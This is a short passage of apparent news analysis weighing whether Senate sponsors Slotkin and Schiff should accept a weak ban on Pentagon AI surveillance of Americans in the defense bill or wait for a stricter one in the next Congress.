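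Negotiators have until January 3, when this Congress ends. Any of these bills that has not become law by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, so Slotkin and Schiff may be able to get a stricter ban by waiting. But Trump could veto a separate surveillance bill much more easily than the bill that authorizes the military's budget, and the next defense bill probably won't pass until late 2027.

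Waiting might still be better if the only available ban exempts all lawful surveillance. Members who voted for that ban could tell voters they had stopped the Pentagon from spying on Americans with AI, and would have less reason to take up the subject again.
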